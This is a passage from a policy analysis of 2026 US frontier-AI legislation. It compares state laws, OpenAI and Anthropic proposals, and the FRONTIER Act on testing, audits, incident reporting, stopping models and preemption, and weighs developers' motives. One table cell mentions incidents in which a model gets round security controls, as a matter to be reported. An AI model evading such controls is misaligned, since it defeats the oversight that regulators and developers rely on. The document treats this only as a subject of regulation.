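On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and companies operating nationwide would still have to meet it. A federal law that replaced all state rules would remove that deadline. It would be harder to decide which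 law is stricter if a state required a public report within 15 days and the federal law required a confidential one within three.

The table compares the main proposals with existing state laws. It uses the accounts above, along with The News International for the FRONTIER Act's power to halt models and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) for the revised bill.

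| Subject | State laws | OpenAI, September | Anthropic's draft, October | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and publication | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new model | Common testing standards | Test models; publish safety plans and reports on new models | Duties on risk transparency; the revision adds disclosure about AI systems that help build new models |
| Outside evaluation | Yearly compliance audits in Illinois from 2028 | Independent assessments | Regular reviews by registered evaluators, who certify themselves | Reviews by evaluators who must meet official requirements |
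| Incidents | Report a few severe kinds to the state | Written notice when a model gets round security controls | Report major incidents to the Commerce Department | Incident reporting, which the revision expands |
| Stopping a model | No specific power | Alignment evaluations before deployment | Court order, only for an imminent catastrophic risk | Government power to halt dangerous models |
| Effect on state laws | – | Support for state bills until Congress acts | Overrides them on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | Overrode them on the same subjects in July; the revision keeps stricter ones |

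CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state bills mirroring industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. A federal law based on those state laws would therefore codify much of what developers began doing voluntarily. OpenAI calls this route "reverse federalism". Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes it as states agreeing on a common approach that then becomes the national standard. The larger changes would be regular outside evaluation and a government power to stop a model.

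Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on another bill, which had no published text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted to give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and to let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state laws. Nearly every serious federal proposal in 2026 thus included preemption, so developers could benefit from the bargain without having to invent it.

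### Why developers might want binding rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both said, in essence, that they wanted a law because AI had become more dangerous. Anthropic is more credible on this because it asked for burdensome duties in June, before the summer's incidents became public. Its June framework would have exposed it to published criticism from evaluators and to penalties based on worldwide revenue. A company interested only in its own convenience would hardly have proposed either. The more modest October draft weakens this argument, though Anthropic may have thought such a bill had a better chance of passing.

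Critics close to the White House argue that the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, NDTV reports. But the proposals, like the state laws, would exempt start-ups, and OpenAI said the rules should cover only the few companies with the most powerful models. The charge is more convincing against the planned standards body. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" and asked who would write the rules. A body that three companies design and largely pay for could certify auditors and methods that suit those three, even without intending to harm competitors.

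Another explanation is that developers would accept disclosure duties in exchange for Congress freeing them from state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's criticism of OpenAI's June blueprint supports this reading. Hashim warns that Anthropic's draft could even forestall stronger regulation, because stricter state laws were on the way. Hashim seems right to focus on future laws, since the three existing state laws are so similar that overriding them would help developers little, while protection from every future state law might be worth a great deal. A binding federal law can therefore forestall regulation too, and a developer can sincerely ask for one while hoping that no more laws follow.

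But both companies also did things that fit the trade poorly. In June, Anthropic wrote that complying with a federal law should not give a developer immunity under state law, a concession it didn't need to make if it mainly wanted relief from the states. In September, OpenAI backed new state bills without waiting for Congress.

Fear of arbitrary government action explains the October draft better than most of these motives do. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious administration, and cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who makes a similar point. The ban on suspensions by any other agency and the requirement for a judge's approval both look like responses to the June suspension. The suspension can't explain why Anthropic wanted a law in the first place, since the company had asked for one before it happened. But the Pentagon had banned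 Anthropic in February, so the company already had some reason to want legal protection.

Developers may accept the voluntary agreements only because they can't get a law. The standards body is the clearest case. According to Stan, the companies first wanted one with federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, so they planned their own. This is close to Lyon's theory that voluntary schemes are a weak substitute for laws that are politically impossible. The theory fits the September accord less well, because the administration organised the accord and itself opposed binding rules.

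That opposition explains what happened to AI legislation in Utah and Colorado much more directly than voluntary disclosure does. In February the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Broadband Breakfast also reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued.

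### After the midterm elections

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. Democrats and outside groups signalled that they would investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, so developers can expect questions about what they omitted as well as what they published.

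The new majorities make a federal law more likely but far from certain. The Democrats have neither the 60 Senate votes that most bills need nor the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a presidential veto. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Trahan was considering going ahead with her revised bill without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will have to start again.

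States may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships. Keith reports that on 1 December Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said he would bring it back. Fiefia accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed broad preemption and said that three years was "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies needed consistent national rules.

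Preemption becomes more valuable to developers as more states legislate, but the leading House bill now offers less of it. Developers' responses to Trahan's revision will therefore help show what they want. A developer that wants stronger duties for the whole industry can support a federal floor, but one that mainly wants to escape state laws would gain little from it and would do better to hold out for the Senate's version or no law at all.
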